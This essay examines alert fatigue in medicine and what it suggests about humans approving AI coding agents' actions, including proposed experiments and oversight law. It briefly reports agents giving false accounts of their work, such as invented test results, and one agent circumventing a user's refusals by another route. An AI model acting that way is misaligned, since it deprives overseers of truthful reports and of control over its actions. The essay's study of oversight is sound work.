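Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received software alerts about possible patients for a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to 35 percent at the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The response rate fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks, according to both Health Data Management and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, though Ancker and colleagues say every week. Two weeks fits the totals better, since 18 such drops would bring 50 percent down to about 31 percent, while 36 would bring it down to about 19 percent.

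These alerts began with a much higher response rate than those in Ancker's study, which left more room for a decline. Habituation could explain the decline, but physicians could also have learned that few of the suggested patients were suitable, or have already asked the most promising ones. The study randomly assigned physicians to receive alerts but didn't vary how often they saw them.

A larger study, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022; a different Wang from the one who surveyed agent systems), examined how quickly physicians responded to a new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, because leaving one in too long can cause an infection. Physicians could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, which then reappeared the next time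 they opened the patient's record. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts for only 1,874 patients and dismissed 91.2 percent of the alerts.

On average, physicians spent 5.90 seconds on their first alert and 2.43 seconds on their 60th. They dismissed 13 percent of alerts in under a second, which is too fast to read the text. Junior and senior physicians had similar response times.

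The researchers also calculated a "habit strength" for each physician, which starts at zero and changes after every alert:

new strength = old strength + *r* × (*a* − old strength)

Here *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *r* sets how fast the habit forms. With *r* at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row bring habit strength to about 0.65. Physicians with stronger habits were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so quickly.

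But this number is only a running record of past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones. It would predict future dismissals even if physicians had good reasons for them, such as a patient who needed the catheter for weeks. The researchers adjusted for each physician's general tendencies and several facts about the patient, but they don't claim that habit caused the dismissals. The faster responses are also ambiguous, because a physician doesn't need six seconds to recognize a paragraph they have seen 59 times. They could dismiss the alert in one second and still think about the catheter at the bedside. The study shows that physicians stopped reading the alert, but not how many catheters stayed in too long as a result.

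Experiments with computer security warnings provide better evidence for habituation because they measured whether people made the right choice. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people who viewed warnings on five consecutive days. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, and it fell less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In a second experiment, 102 students installed phone apps over three weeks and were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. At first they refused 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, the rate was 55 percent among students who always saw the same design and 76 percent among those who saw changing designs. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so overload is an unlikely cause. They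 may have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm, but both groups could have learned that, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them. At least part of the decline therefore probably came from seeing the same design repeatedly.

Developers of agents could try changing how approval requests look, but the students had an easier task than people reviewing an agent's actions. The students knew exactly which four permissions to look for, and about a third of the warnings contained one. A new colour may get a reviewer to read a command that deletes .tmp files, but it won't show what is in the files.

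### What doctors notice and what researchers count

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. Between them, their accounts fit all three explanations. Some doctors said their eyes passed over familiar alerts. One described getting up to ten alerts in a single encounter and struggling to tell which mattered. Others had come to distrust the system after too many irrelevant alerts. The doctors described the number of alerts as a problem only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

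One doctor doubted that a new design would help for long, since people would stop noticing any typeface or colour after seeing it 20 times in a day. This is consistent with Vance's result, because the students' warnings kept changing. Other doctors had started to pay attention again after making an error, then went back to clicking through alerts.

Some of the interviews suggest that repetition isn't always necessary for doctors to start dismissing alerts. New doctors learned that this was normal by watching their colleagues, much as colleagues had advised the resident in the Garcia case to ignore alerts. A developer could pick up the same habit from a teammate before answering many requests. Neither a new design nor a lighter load would do much to prevent that.

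Newton and colleagues also found that a quick dismissal can reflect skill. Several doctors said they could recognize an alert at a glance, and some found alerts useful even though they usually dismissed them. A slow response might mean careful thought or a confusing alert. But interviews are limited too, because people may not notice their attention slipping.

Most research on alert fatigue doesn't measure what is needed to tell whether repetition itself wears down attention. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported data on alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. By that definition, a hospital with many alerts has alert fatigue even if its doctors respond perfectly. Only three reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate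 or inappropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. They have not tested the measure. For AI agents, this would mean tracking whether a user's detection rate falls over time while the requests stay equally difficult.

Ray and colleagues also warn against blaming every bad override on fatigue. In Nanji's outpatient study, doctors were often wrong to override drug interaction alerts, even though they overrode them less often than several other types. Ray and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have misjudged how serious the interactions were. If so, explaining the danger better in each alert would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

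### Reviewers of AI-written code

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a preprint on code review, in which a person reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 AI-written changes to open-source projects. These reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

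The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

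Approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent by July. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. This comparison is between groups, although 728 people reviewed both kinds of change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the AI would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. The researchers take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less.

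But better AI code could produce much of the same pattern. The companies behind the study's four main agents updated them during 2025. If the agents made fewer mistakes, reviewers who read as carefully as before would approve more changes and comment less. The reviewers whose approvals rose most would also tend to be those whose comments fell most, which is what the researchers found. Better AI code also would not raise approval of human-written changes.

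The researchers reply that the size of the changes stayed about the same, so the AI wasn't just submitting easier work. They also analysed each reviewer separately and found that approval rose with the reviewer's experience and had little to do with the date, which should have mattered more if the agents had improved. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience might also improve the code, if reviewers learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

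The median time from submission to review also increased, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a change spent waiting, so reviewers could still have been clicking faster. The increase may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog, which would make overload a plausible cause too.

Even the later approval rate was far below the 97 percent for Claude Code's approval requests, but the two figures aren't comparable because many code reviews contain comments without a verdict.

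### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Companies can cut uninformative requests before the cause is known. That should help under any of the three explanations, as long as reviewers still see the dangerous requests. The cause matters more for later decisions, such as whether to spend money on rotating reviewers or on better filters.

An experiment could answer this by varying the number of requests and the share of harmful ones independently. For example, researchers could randomly assign developers to receive either 20 or 100 requests a day, with either 1 or 10 percent of them harmful at each volume. The harmful requests would be planted errors that do no damage, drawn from the same pool for every group and placed at random positions. All developers would take part for the same number of weeks. Researchers would tell them right away when they approved a planted error, because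 otherwise they might never notice how common harmful requests were.

If overload matters most, developers with 100 requests a day should do worse from the first day, whatever the share of harmful ones. If habituation matters most, detection should decline in all four groups as the requests add up. Developers in the slower groups should then do about as badly at their 100th request, on day five, as those in the faster groups do at theirs, on day one, apart from any overnight recovery. If learning matters most, the detection rate should fall furthest where only 1 percent of requests are harmful. The researchers could test this by swapping the shares halfway through and seeing whether detection followed after a delay. They could also change how the box looks for half the participants, which should reduce habituation but have little lasting effect on the other causes.

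The researchers would also have to record refusals of harmless requests, the number missing from the tester study. A developer who has become more trusting may refuse fewer requests of every kind but still refuse dangerous ones more often than harmless ones, while one who has stopped reading will refuse both at about the same rate.

The experiment would be a manageable size. Each group would need about 105 planted errors early on and another 105 late to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the testers', from 17 to 5 percent. Planted errors would accumulate most slowly in the group with 20 requests a day, 1 percent of them harmful, where each developer would see one planted error per working week. About 105 developers would be enough for that group, and Anthropic's vendor recruited ten times as many testers for a single study.

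## Whether a recorded reason shows that anyone judged the case

Clinicians often have to give a reason when they override a medication alert, while users usually don't have to explain why they approve an AI agent's action. Hospitals keep the clinicians' reasons. If those reasons were reliable, asking for one would be an easy way to tell careful review from reflexive clicking.

### What clinicians enter

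*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013), by Sarah Slight and colleagues, studied Harvard-affiliated practices that had three grades of drug interaction alert. For the most serious, the prescriber had to stop one of the two drugs. The mildest appeared without interrupting anyone. The middle grade covered combinations likely to cause serious injury, and to override one of these alerts, the prescriber had to choose a reason from a list. Prescribers could say that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already taken both drugs without trouble, or that there was no good substitute. They could also choose "other", which came with a box for an explanation.

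Other hospitals require a reason less often. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* studied a hospital in Jeddah where the software required a reason only for overriding the most severe of its four grades of alert.

In Slight's sample of 496 overrides, clinicians said they would monitor the patient in 44 percent. This was also the most common reason at the Saudi hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, at 33 percent. It is the first option in Slight's list, so some clinicians may have chosen it for that reason alone. Slight and colleagues suspect that some picked a reason at random to get on with the medication order. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test whether an option's position affected how often it was chosen, but neither study did so.

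Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and left the box empty in 80 of them.

### Checking the reasons against the records

Slight and colleagues screened out 158 overrides as inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination was too dangerous. For the remaining 338, a pharmacist read the patient's record from the date of the alert onwards. A promise to monitor counted as kept if someone ordered the right test within three days for the drug methotrexate, or within three weeks for a blood-clotting test.

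| Reason given | Overrides | Passed the first screening | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | 218 | 121 | 43 |
| Will adjust dose | 84 | 35 | 21 |
| Already tolerated | 78 | 78 | 63 |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| All remaining answers (by subtraction) | 36 | 24 | 17 |
| **Total** | **496** | **338** | **214** |

Clinicians kept only 43 of the 121 promises to monitor, or 36 percent, although the software let them order tests while the alert was on the screen. Some may have given the reason sincerely, meaning to order the test later, and then forgotten, but the patient still went without it. The true share may be somewhat higher, because patients could have had tests outside this group of hospitals. The sample also came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most, and others may follow through more often.

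In 70 of the 80 cases with blank answers, the record contained a possible reason for the override, and in 47 the patient had taken both drugs before. A reason that a researcher finds in the record afterwards may not be one the clinician had in mind. Still, a hospital that used the reasons clinicians entered to identify careless prescribers would have suspected many whose decisions were defensible and trusted many who never ordered the test.

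The table also shows a problem with the study's best-known result, that 68 percent of the overrides were appropriate. Every override marked "already tolerated" or left unexplained passed the first screening, because the rules sent those cases straight to the record review. Only 56 percent of the promises to monitor passed. A clinician who clicked "other" and typed nothing was more likely to have the override judged appropriate than one who made a specific promise. If we count only overrides that passed the screening and had support in the record, the share falls from 68 to 43 percent. Rules like these may help explain the much lower figure for interaction alerts in Nanji's outpatient study.

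### A reason that colleagues can read

A clinician who breaks a promise to monitor may never hear about it. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested a prompt with more at stake. It concerned prescribing antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which guidelines advise against. The trial randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to get none, some or all of three measures for 18 months.

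The trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes a measure called accountable justification. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the software displayed a summary of the guideline. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to write a reason, with no preset options. The prompt warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the order required no explanation.

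Another measure, peer comparison, was a regular email that told clinicians whether they were among the 10 percent who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Those who weren't got the subject line "You are not a top performer." The third was an on-screen list of other treatments.

MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the rates before the trial and at its end, and CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates for the year after the measures stopped. The follow-up was a separate analysis, so its starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones.

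| Share of visits with an unnecessary antibiotic | Before | End of trial | Start of follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in practices that got none of the measures. Everyone had received education about the guidelines and knew they were in a study, which may account for part of that drop. The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* reports reductions of 5.2 and 7.0 points beyond this general decline. The group rates show that the larger reduction came from accountable justification, so the prompt prevented about seven prescriptions per 100 visits for these illnesses.

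*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three measures, found that none had a significant effect on prescribing for these diagnoses. Prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across the whole study, which left little for any one measure to improve. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials in children, found that measures with accountability and feedback reduced prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

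### Audience or effort

The prompt may have worked because colleagues might read the answer, or because typing is a nuisance. Several results support the first explanation. The clinicians in Slight's study could also type a reason but usually left the box empty, whereas in the trial an empty box put an embarrassing sentence in the patient's record. The peer comparison emails required no typing and worked nearly as well as the prompt. The list of alternatives added something to the clinician's screen without asking for an explanation, and it was not reliably better than no measure.

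But the trial didn't test the effect of an audience separately from the rest of the prompt. Persell and colleagues also expected the guideline summary to help, as well as the extra effort, which made not prescribing the easier choice. The emails went to each clinician individually, so they may have worked more through measurement and competition than through being watched by colleagues. A direct test would give two groups the same text box and tell only one that colleagues would read the answers.

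The alerts were also unusually good, because the software raised them for diagnoses where guidelines gave clear advice and suppressed them for patients whose other illnesses might justify an antibiotic. Clinicians probably had more reason to heed them than the interaction alerts for older patients, of which one in eleven warranted action. Clinicians could also avoid some of the pressure by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic can be appropriate. The trial's main measure therefore didn't count antibiotics for sinusitis, but its plan included secondary measures of such prescriptions, which could help to detect whether clinicians did this.

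After the prompts ended, the rate in the accountable justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent within a year and no longer differed significantly from the rate in practices without any measure. The clinicians had apparently not formed a lasting habit after 18 months of having to explain themselves. The peer comparison group still did better than the practices without any measure. CIDRAP quotes the researchers as suggesting that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of the clinicians' professional self-image. A company that adopts a justification prompt for AI approvals should therefore expect to keep it running.

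### What an approval leaves behind

The record of an AI approval usually contains less information than Slight had. It may show who clicked and when, but not whether the user checked the command. If the user had already set a standing rule, no one clicked to approve that command.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive. The rest described attacks that someone had shown to be possible, or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't convey what the action would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

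In most of these cases, nobody judged the action that went wrong, even if the user had agreed in advance to let it run. The uninformative requests are a different problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. A careful user could approve it and sincerely write "standard installation step" as the reason.

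Users have little reason to report a dangerous command that they refused, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often review fails. The agent's model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, again with overlap, so people were not the most common cause.

Having the agent write the explanation wouldn't help much. Among reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent, for instance by inventing test results. Zhong and colleagues propose a better record. Their software, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area, lists the files each command actually changed, and makes nothing permanent until the user accepts it. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents that could see this list noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the user would have to notice it.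 For the .tmp command, the list would at least name the file with the colleague's results.

### What repeated approval means

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. In the survey, 34 percent of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approved requests by default.

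Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that software shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. Suppose a tool uses past decisions to determine when to stop asking for approval, and a developer approves 50 deletions in an afternoon because of a deadline. If the tool treats those approvals as a preference, it will let the agent delete files without asking the next morning, when the developer would have had time to look.

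These answers are self-reported and not always consistent. Seventy percent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully. Many may save their attention for requests that look dangerous, since about 77 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The volunteers may also have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

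Fifty-eight percent of respondents asked for lasting information or audit logs of what the agent had done. But 42 percent sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning or skipped it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information, so a longer log might go unread too.

The interviews also suggest that a reason may be more useful for a refusal than for an approval. One developer refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject either a single action or a whole approach. An instruction such as "Don't delete these files by any method" tells the agent more than a click on "deny" does. Because users refuse so few actions, explaining every refusal would take little time.

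### Asking for reasons from people who approve AI actions

A company could copy the antibiotic prompt for a few kinds of risky action. Before an agent deletes files outside version control, the developer would have to write why the deletion is safe, and everyone who shares the project would receive the explanation. In the .tmp example, the developer might write "leftovers from the build, nobody needs them". A developer who knows that a colleague will read that sentence may check who created the files.

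However, if the colleague reads it only after the deletion, the results may be gone. In 40 percent of Zhong's reports where the outcome was known, the loss was at least partly permanent. The colleague's reading would prevent harm, as well as encourage care, only if the deletion were delayed until then or could be reversed.

Asking for a reason every time would be a mistake. Answering 100 requests a day at 20 seconds each would take more than half an hour, and users would soon type "ok" or have an AI model write a plausible reason. People who work alone also have no colleagues to read their reasons.

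Companies could check some of the reasons, as Slight did. The most useful reasons for this make a claim that someone can verify later, such as "I have a backup" rather than "looks fine." Even if that claim is true, it shows only that the backup existed, so planted errors would still be a better way to measure whether reviewers notice danger.

### Whether the approver deserves the blame

A record that names the approver also gives an organization someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to a failed automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. In the Garcia case, this would be the nurse who handed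 over the tablets, although a doctor and a pharmacist had approved them and they had passed the barcode scan.

Ben Green (2022) extends the criticism to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After surveying 41 such policies, he argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so a requirement for human review can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is justified and that there is evidence the proposed form of oversight works.

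Doctors who use AI face a version of this problem. In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors, yet hold them responsible for knowing when to override it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summary of the article, people consistently see the doctor as more liable than the hospital, the AI vendor or the regulator when AI contributes to a bad outcome. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers would leave the decision with doctors, but they want hospitals to share the burden by providing checklists, data on where the AI has been right and wrong, and practice in simulations.

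However, people often take more care when they have to answer for a decision, and the antibiotic trial is some evidence of that. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this idea in a simulated flight task with automated aids. Volunteers who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors, but accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. This is a problem for software teams, because a developer who approves a command is often accountable for meeting a deadline.

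The effect may also be weaker among professionals. In Mosier's earlier simulator study, in which pilots shut down a working engine after a false fire warning, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

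Both sides can be right because they have different failures in mind. Accountability can help only if a more careful person would have seen the problem. Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown, and some might have refused if they had expected to explain themselves to a coworker. But even a careful reader could not have learned about the colleague's results from the text of the .tmp command. Blaming the developer for that approval would be unfair and would probably teach developers to write safer-sounding reasons. A user who turned off all requests can be held accountable for choosing that setting, but they never judged the command that later did the damage.

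### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary coding agents will mostly fall outside this category. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

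These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act meets some of the critics' demands, since it puts duties on developers and employers as well as the reviewer. But it mostly concerns what overseers can do, and Green objects that people who can override a system often don't. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, unlike the EU rules for airport baggage screeners.

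Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. With some exceptions for police and border work, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The system must log who checked the match, but neither Article 14 nor the Act's logging rules require them to record why they agreed.

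## Whether clinicians' expertise and feedback carry over

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, and clinicians have more relevant training than most people who will approve an AI agent's actions. They have spent years learning what drugs do, and they usually meet the patient. Presumably they also see the results, since a patient who reacts badly to a drug gets sicker or comes back. If expertise and feedback explain why so many overrides are sound, approvals will be less reliable when the person approving has neither.

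### Who has seen the evidence

A doctor who switches a patient from one blood thinner to another orders the new drug and stops the old one around the same time. Prescribing software may still count the old order as active and warn that the patient is on both. The doctor can safely override this alert without looking anything up, because they already know their own plan, which the software lacks. In other cases, the patient supplies the missing fact. A record may list an allergy to a pill that combines the painkiller acetaminophen with another drug. An order for plain acetaminophen will then set off an alert, but the patient may be able to tell the doctor that they have taken it for years.

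With an AI agent, the reviewer often has less information than the system under review. By the time a coding agent asks to run a command, it may have read 60 files, run the project's tests twice and searched the error log, but the request shows the user one line. A skilled developer will know what the command does in general, but whether it is safe here depends on the contents of those files. The developer could read them too, but that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

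Part of the clinician's advantage carries over, because users know some things that the agent doesn't. They know what they meant by the task and things that nobody wrote down, such as a colleague's habit of keeping results in temporary files.

Expertise can also make it reasonable to skip a warning. Wang and colleagues, who studied the catheter alert in Singapore, cite earlier research in which senior doctors read 17 percent of their alerts and junior doctors read 78 percent. A senior doctor who has already considered the danger loses little by skipping the alert. A senior developer takes a bigger risk by skipping an approval request, because the agent chose the command and the developer hasn't considered it.

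### Nurse practitioners and physicians

One comparison suggests that training affects how often clinicians accept alerts. Ancker and colleagues studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) at clinics in New York. The nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and the physicians 0.2 percent. After adjustment for the patients' illnesses, the number of alerts and other factors, nurse practitioners were about 4.6 times as likely to accept an alert. Because the study included so few nurse practitioners, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 12.

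Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the software more than physicians do because they have had less training in pharmacology, or that they may follow guidelines more closely. The responses to reminders about recommended care fit the first explanation better. If nurse practitioners followed guidelines more closely, they should have accepted more of these reminders than physicians did, but the acceptance rates were not reliably different (22.7 percent for nurse practitioners and 21.0 percent for physicians).

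We can't tell from either explanation which group was right, because nobody reviewed the overrides. Out of 1,000 drug alerts, the nurse practitioners accepted about nine and the physicians two. If the seven extra alerts the nurse practitioners accepted pointed to real dangers, the physicians were overconfident. If they were false positives, some of the nurse practitioners' patients went without the best drug for them. Both groups may also have overridden most of the alerts that deserved action. If one alert in eleven deserved it, as in the study of older patients, about 91 of the 1,000 would have, and even the nurse practitioners would have overridden more than 80 of those.

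If less training does make people defer to software, users without much expertise will approve more of an agent's commands, including the harmful ones.

### What happens after an override

Wong and colleagues (2018), as summarized by Poly and colleagues, looked for harm after 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Two pharmacists judged whether each override was appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know the pharmacists' verdicts, checked for adverse drug events (injuries from a drug). They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

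| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Patient's age | 11.1 | 0 |

The two headline rates are unweighted averages of the five rows, so 21 overrides of age alerts count as much as about 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. But inappropriate overrides had the worse rate in every row, and the ratio for interaction alerts alone is still almost six to one.

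The study's definitions may account for part of that gap. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier heart tracing when they judged an override, and the researchers counted a sufficiently abnormal tracing afterwards as harm. An override for a patient whose tracing was already abnormal could therefore look both inappropriate and harmful. For 52 of the 56 events, the reviewers thought the drug was only a possible cause.

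The reviewers found these events by searching patients' records, so the clinicians who overrode the alerts may not have known about them. At least 36 of the 56 events were changes on a heart tracing, which a patient may not feel. By the time such a change appeared, the clinician might have gone home or handed the patient to another team. The study didn't measure how many of these clinicians found out.

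Even a clinician who heard about every event would get misleading feedback. Of 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, about 89 would have led to no harm that the reviewers could find. Someone who learned only from outcomes would correctly conclude that even a bad override usually turns out fine, which would encourage more bad overrides.

In *The national cost of adverse drug events*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018) estimated that clinicians in American hospitals inappropriately overrode 5.5 million medication alerts, which would have caused about 196,600 adverse drug events and cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion. They took a random sample of 40,990 adult inpatients at one Boston hospital, added figures from the medical literature and extrapolated to the country with three regression models. Wang and colleagues, who cite the estimate, say it covers 2014 and give the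 total number of overrides as 57.6 million.

These numbers depend on how well one hospital represents the rest and on the rates used in the models, so the national figure is best read as a rough guess. The numbers imply that about 10 percent of overrides were inappropriate and that 3.6 percent of those did harm. Nanji's reviewers judged about 40 percent of the inpatient overrides they assessed inappropriate, and in Wong's study possible harm followed at least 11 percent of inappropriate overrides of all types. With those rates, the models would produce a total more than ten times as high. But many of the possible harms in Wong's study may have had other causes, and its intensive-care patients were unusually fragile.

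Taken at face value, the estimate implies about one harmful event for every 290 overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* reports a similar rate from outpatient prescriptions, where software had to show more than 300 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event. At that rate, a primary care clinician who gets 1,000 drug alerts a year might be involved in about three such events, which is too few to learn from when each involves a different patient and has other possible explanations.

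Clinicians get better feedback on renewals because they can see how the patient has done on the drugs so far. But feedback about serious harm is too rare and unclear to explain why most overrides are sound. Clinicians' training and knowledge of the patient are more likely explanations, so it matters less than one might think that users of AI agents can't see outcomes as a doctor can.

### Agent errors that show and agent errors that don't

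Some agent errors produce feedback much faster than a drug does. If a developer approves a command that deletes a live database, the product stops working almost at once, and the developer will immediately suspect the command they just approved. They will probably read database commands carefully for a long time afterward.

A leak gives no such signal. If an agent sends customer records to an outside address, the originals stay in place and everything keeps working. The developer may find out months later from an angry customer, after approving thousands of other requests, or may never find out. We should therefore expect users to learn much more caution about actions that break things than about actions that disclose information. Collections of public incident reports, such as the one Zhong and colleagues compiled, will probably undercount leaks for the same reason.

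Hospitals that use AI have a similar problem. Healthcare Innovation quotes Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation at Duke Health, as saying that many AI-related safety issues remain invisible unless users happen to report them. Often nobody can link an incident to a particular AI system. Duke is adding a flag to its incident reports so staff can mark cases that involved AI. MedStar Health, a hospital group, has a similar flag, but its human-factors director, Raj Ratwani, calls it a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem the AI caused.

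Coding agents have an advantage here because their software can log every command. A company that discovers a leak can trace it to one action and tell the person who approved that action. But someone has to discover the leak first, which takes more than a log of commands.

### Physicians who check AI drafts

In some hospitals, physicians also review AI-drafted replies to questions that patients send through online portals. The physician checks and edits the draft, then sends it. This is much closer to approving an agent's action than overriding an alert is.

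Ratwani said in a talk that 75 percent of physicians in a simulation of this job missed the error in an AI draft. That percentage alone doesn't show which kinds of error they missed or whether they were careless or misled. Still, medical training didn't make the physicians reliable reviewers, even in their own field. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands, but the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

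Ratwani's explanation is that people in general are bad at watching for rare problems. Some errors would also be hard for even an attentive reader to notice. When his organisation evaluated AI software that writes up patients' visits, it found several errors per visit, including omissions of critical information that doctor and patient had discussed. Nothing on the page looks wrong when a sentence is missing, so the reader has to remember the fact or look it up, just as the developer has to know about the files behind a command.

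AHRQ cites research in which 7.1 percent of AI-drafted replies to patients posed a severe risk of harm. If physicians sent every draft and missed those errors as often as in the simulation, about 5 in 100 messages would pose that risk. The real share is probably lower. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they did use. A physician who already knows the answer can write it without the draft. Users of coding agents are less free to do the work themselves, because they delegated it to avoid doing it.

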